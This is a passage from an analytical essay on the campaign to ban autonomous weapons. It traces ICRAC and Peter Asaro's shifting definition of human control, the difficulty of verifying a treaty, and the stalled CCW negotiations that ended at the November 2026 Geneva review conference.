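| Drone that selects people | Banned | Banned, even under human control |
| Remotely piloted drone | Not covered | Not covered |

Docherty settled the campaign's position on missile defence when she wrote that a final treaty would be unlikely to restrict the US Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, because they work within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a person to override them. For tank-seeking munitions, the two-tier approach is clearly more permissive than the original demand. In 2013 Noel Sharkey of ICRAC described killer robots as weapons that, "once launched", can identify and attack targets without further human involvement, a description that covers these munitions.

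A drone that picks out a person and waits for an operator's approval is harder to classify. The campaign and the ICRC define an autonomous weapon as one that needs no such approval, so the prohibition on targeting people would not cover this drone. The campaign's general duty of human control might still apply, since Docherty says that flipping a switch is not enough. The ICRC's 2026 paper excludes computer tools that help people decide. This gap matters because, as ICRAC warned at the UN in May 2025, some systems produce lists of targets faster than people can check them.

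### How far did Asaro move?

Asaro began with a stricter idea of human control than the campaign adopted. Speaking for ICRAC in Geneva on 26 March 2019, he proposed that a commander or operator must be fully aware of the situation in the target area for each attack, think actively about every target with enough time to deliberate, and be able to call off any attack quickly. He added that states that wanted genuine human control "would not be using autonomous weapons systems". Even a carefully regulated tank-seeking munition fails these conditions, because nobody considers the particular tank before the munition strikes it.

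In his February 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, Asaro suggested how a treaty might apply a standard of control. Negotiators could require each state to "demonstrate how the humans are in control of that system" instead of defining autonomy technically. This would avoid a long dispute over which machines count as autonomous, and it would shift the burden of proof to the government that wants the weapon, as Nash's workshop had proposed in 2013. States would still have to agree on what counts as control, though that would probably be easier than defining autonomy.

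By May 2025 Asaro was arguing from the ICRC's two-tier outline. Regulated weapons could automatically target military vehicles and installations if people could safely supervise the weapons. They could not target people, for the moral reasons he had long given. They also could not target civilian objects, such as bridges, even when an army was using them and the laws of war would allow a commander to attack them.

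The newer position partly clarifies ICRAC's founding text and partly retreats from it. In 2009, the founders objected to machines deciding to kill people. Allowing a machine to shoot down a missile is consistent with that objection, and the Berlin Statement had already allowed for some defensive systems. The limit concerning civilian objects also makes the position more precise.

Asaro softened his position on machines that attack occupied vehicles. ICRAC's wording in 2009 and 2013 would have covered a machine that attacks a tank and its crew. In 2020, Asaro said the campaign was not trying to ban missile defences because they don't target vehicles or buildings with people inside. He later made an exception for tanks, which changes the meaning of human control from judging every attack to setting limits within which a machine may attack.

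### Could anyone verify the treaty?

Critics of a ban objected that a government could install the forbidden software at the last minute. At Nash's workshop in 2013, participants discussed this objection and replied that other treaties offered models for checking compliance, but they did not say which would work for software. The two-tier approach makes the problem worse in one respect, because a drone that may legally attack tanks could become illegal if its owner loaded a target profile for people, and it would look the same from outside.

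Asaro accepted in 2020 that verification would be "more challenging" than for nuclear weapons, which need large industrial sites and leave radiological and seismic signs. He didn't think it was impossible, and said that states would largely have to decide whether they wanted it. He proposed concentrating on use, because governments punish states that use chemical weapons and could do the same with autonomous ones.

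One weakness of the comparison is that chemical weapons leave traces in soil and victims' bodies, while a strike by an autonomous drone may look just like one a pilot ordered. Investigators would need the weapon's records, which the government that fired it would normally hold. A treaty could require states to keep such records, as Christof Heyns had recommended in 2013, but states would also have to share them. Docherty's paper proposes reporting, "cooperative compliance mechanisms" and "rigorous verification measures" but doesn't say how inspectors would examine code.

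ICRAC said in a technical statement in May 2025 that methods for verifying and validating AI systems "do not yet exist, if they are possible at all". It was referring to tests of whether a weapon works reliably, not checks on whether a state obeys a treaty. But a state that cannot test its own weapon can hardly demonstrate that people control it. One advantage of Asaro's rule, which makes governments prove control, is that this inability would count against the weapon.

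### Did the weapons arrive on time?

In 2020 Asaro recalled that when the campaign began "we said it would be about five to ten years" before armies started to field the weapons, which would mean between 2018 and 2023. Goose gave a much looser forecast at the London conference, saying that acquisition might be "5, 10, 20, even 30 years down the road" and that the estimate depended on what one meant by a fully autonomous weapon.

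Asaro thought the shorter forecast was about right. In February 2020 he said that countries were testing autonomous weapons but weren't actively using them in war zones, and that there was "not really a 'fielded' autonomous weapons system". He excluded missile defences as older systems that the campaign did not want to ban.

The ICRC's 2026 paper, whose text dates from December 2025, describes the use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict as already "a reality". Its examples include mines, some munitions that find targets with their own sensors, ships' missile defences and certain loitering munitions, which wait over an area before attacking. Militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. On this definition, autonomous weapons existed long before the campaign, since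 states were already making rules for automatic naval mines in 1907.

Asaro's 2020 statement was therefore too strong if it referred to autonomous weapons in general. Warships have crews, so his reason for setting missile defences aside does not cover everything on the ICRC's list, which is based partly on an expert meeting the ICRC held in 2016. His statement is easier to defend if he meant mobile machines that hunt a range of targets without supervision, which is closer to what the campaign had in mind in 2013.

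It is less certain whether armies now use machines of that kind. The ICRC reports that militaries are widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons, and are developing "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions. It cites, among other sources for these trends, a March 2021 report by UN experts on the war in Libya. In describing current practice, however, the ICRC gives no example other than mines of an autonomous weapon that armies use to target people. The five-to-ten-year forecast was roughly right about the direction of military technology, but this evidence does not show that the weapon campaigners feared most was in regular use by 2023, or even by the end of 2025.

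## How have governments answered, and why is there still no treaty?

Governments agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but after more than twelve years of talks they have not begun to negotiate a treaty. Their latest attempt ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules. Opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, kept any commitment to such rules out of the final decision.

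### From moratoria to expert meetings

In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns recommended that each state declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using autonomous weapons until governments agreed on an international framework. Any government could have done this alone, without a treaty. Instead, the discussion moved to the CCW, whose member states first met on the subject in May 2014. ICRAC counted that meeting as fulfilling the first part of its mission, since its founders had asked for international talks in 2009.

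The talks were informal until 2017, when a Group of Governmental Experts took them over. The campaign hoped for quick results. Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* asked states to agree on a negotiating mandate by the end of 2018 and conclude a protocol banning fully autonomous weapons by the end of 2019. A CCW protocol binds the states that accept it.

Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiations in 2018, and none of the 88 countries at that year's meeting objected to further discussion. But Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States indicated that they could not support a new treaty in the CCW or anywhere else, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018). The institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, also reported that Russia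 alone had got the next year's talks cut from ten days to seven.

The CCW's 2021 review conference produced no mandate either. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) named Russia, India and the United States among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty. States agreed only to ten days of meetings in 2022, a result that Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* blamed on "a handful of states". In 2023 they extended the expert group's work to 2026 and broadened its task slightly, as Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains. The group was to develop, by consensus, a set of elements for a possible instrument, which is diplomats' term for any agreed text, binding or not.

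The UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states backed the 2025 resolution. At least 96 states attended informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, where Asaro read ICRAC's statements. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) notes that the consultations let delegations without a seat in the Geneva group learn and take part.

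The expert group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Most countries at the meeting supported a draft text, but two diplomatic sources told the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", though the report left states free to go further in November.

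### The November 2026 review conference

Two proposals for a negotiating mandate were ready before the conference met. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Their proposal did not specify what the protocol would prohibit. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's committees, then suggested a slower timetable. He proposed 15 negotiating days a year for two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

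Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, Monday 16 November, in a dispute over whether the European Union, an observer, could speak. States continued in informal, closed sessions without the observers. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure.

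The United States then proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A clear majority backed Schialer's plan instead, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Løvold gives the most detailed account of what happened to the plan in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a Geneva group that favours a treaty, but Rauf gives the same account of the final wording. The table shows the main versions of the text.

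| Version | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol, in draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
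| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had already given up the promise that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. "Prohibitions and restrictions" comes almost word for word from the CCW's full title, the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. Russia was thus refusing to say in advance that a new CCW agreement would prohibit or restrict the use of weapons, which is the convention's purpose.

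The expert group is now due to report in 2028. The final decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, according to a Politico report cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). States could still turn the result into a protocol, but only if a later CCW meeting agreed by consensus.

Russia held out longest over the wording, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Russia's objections may have spared some of these governments from having to block the text themselves.

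A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. That fear was reasonable, since the expert group's mandate was about to run out and any one state could have blocked its renewal. But each concession showed Russia and the United States that the majority cared more about keeping the talks going than about getting a particular result.

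### A failure or a small step?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, told reporters that multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement", but she also described a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

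Campaigners were harsher. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London and a member of ICRAC, called the decision a "damp squib outcome" and said it raised doubts about whether the CCW was still a viable place to negotiate. Reuters, NPR, ABC News and Løvold do not quote Asaro.

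The more hopeful reading has some support. The expert group's old task was to find elements for a possible instrument, and its new one is to write the instrument by a fixed date. The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva decision leaves open both what the instrument will contain and whether it will be binding, and a single state can block agreement on either. In an August strategy paper, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already written that "nothing less" than a move to negotiations would be acceptable in 2026, and by that standard the conference failed.

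### How many states want a treaty?

The published counts range from 76 to 163 because they measure different things. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported starting negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the middle of the November conference, gives the number that support such an instrument. A government can want a treaty in principle without being ready to open talks on one, so the difference is not proof that 22 governments changed their minds in ten weeks. Reuters' "around 100" is close to the campaign's number.

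The campaign also keeps a longer-running tally of state positions, which stands at 130. The CCW has only 128 parties, so the tally must include countries that had no vote in Geneva. It is a better guide to how many governments might attend a treaty conference elsewhere than to the balance of positions inside the CCW.

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which Løvold presents as evidence of broad support for international controls. This is the largest figure for government support but the least useful for judging support for a treaty, because a government can vote for a resolution like this and still resist binding rules when the text is negotiated.

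All these figures come from organisations that want a treaty or from journalists reporting on the talks. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a majority of CCW states favour binding rules, because the opponents do not dispute it. They rely on the consensus rule, under which a majority is not enough to adopt a treaty.

### Why has the majority not prevailed?

Campaigners most often blame that rule. In a report on alternatives to the CCW, Human Rights Watch (2022) listed it alongside three other obstacles: member states' lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines, and threats to the inclusion of all participants. The exclusion of observers in November 2026 was a clear example of the third. Russia's method was also familiar. Before the conference, Reaching Critical Will had described how states at earlier CCW meetings refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers and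 insisted on informal sessions.

The consensus rule lets a few states stop a treaty, and military interest in autonomy helps explain why they want to. The same rule applied in 1995, when the CCW's members agreed to ban blinding lasers, but armies had little use for a weapon designed to blind people. They expect much more from autonomy. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference, and drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. In 2013, Brian Wood saw the interests of five countries as the main obstacle, and press accounts name all of them except China among the states that resisted binding rules.

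The governments that resist a treaty hold that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, as they cover every other weapon. They say a new agreement should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary", in the words that entered the Geneva text. The United States has added that the technology might spare civilians. On this view, if commanders must already distinguish civilians from fighters and remain responsible for what their weapons do, a treaty could add little and might outlaw something useful.

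The two sides agree on part of this. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that "the commander remains accountable" for the lawful use of force, which few opponents of a treaty would deny. The two sides disagree over whether general duties are precise enough. Those duties do not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search, over how large an area, or how well its operator must understand it. States have added specific rules before, since the CCW's five protocols deal with weapons to which the general law already applied. If existing law did settle these questions, writing the answers into a binding protocol should restrict the objecting states very little. Their resistance suggests that they expect the answers to limit them.

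The campaign's own strategy may have contributed to the deadlock. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They thought the campaign unlikely to win a treaty because it had modelled itself on these earlier successes instead of fitting its strategy to autonomous weapons. They recommended changes to its forum, its arguments and the design of the rules it sought.

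The campaign had already begun to change its proposed treaty by moving from a simple ban to prohibitions combined with regulation, but it did less to change the forum. The landmine campaigners turned away from the CCW in 1996, when it produced only tighter restrictions, and had a treaty the next year. Opponents of autonomous weapons have talked of leaving since at least 2018. In December 2021, Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots expected countries such as New Zealand and Austria to begin negotiations elsewhere, but both were still asking for a CCW mandate in 2026. After eight years without effect, the threat to leave presumably worries Russia very little. Even so, a better strategy could at most have produced a treaty without the main military powers, because no choice of arguments or forum would have removed their interest in the weapons.

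### Could states negotiate elsewhere?

States could try to get around the veto by using Article 8 of the CCW. As Stop Killer Robots explained in its August paper, the article lets any state or group of states propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. A month after the paper, Human Rights Watch had counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations, so there may already be enough votes. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so a single country might still be able to block it.

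A process outside the CCW would avoid that problem. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, or willing governments could hold their own conference, as Norway and others did in the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's Max Tegmark responded to the November decision by urging frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". Rauf expects states to be more patient. He told Deen that a new Oslo Process would depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority has the political will to act if the CCW achieves nothing.

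If the talks moved to another forum, the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties. As in his earlier comparisons with landmines and chemical weapons, Asaro argues that a treaty can still hamper the trade in a weapon and help governments punish its use, including through sanctions on countries that never accepted the rule.

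This argument is weaker for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Dozens of countries made mines, so a treaty among willing states could end much of the production and trade. The countries least likely to sign are the main developers of advanced autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that simpler ones are already easy to buy or build, including for criminal groups. A treaty could give its members a reason to control sales of these simpler weapons and their parts. It would do much less to limit the arsenals of the United States and Russia, unless their allies joined and refused to take part in operations that used autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the governments that resisted binding rules in November, and France and Germany wanted something weaker than a protocol, so allies are not yet likely to apply that pressure.
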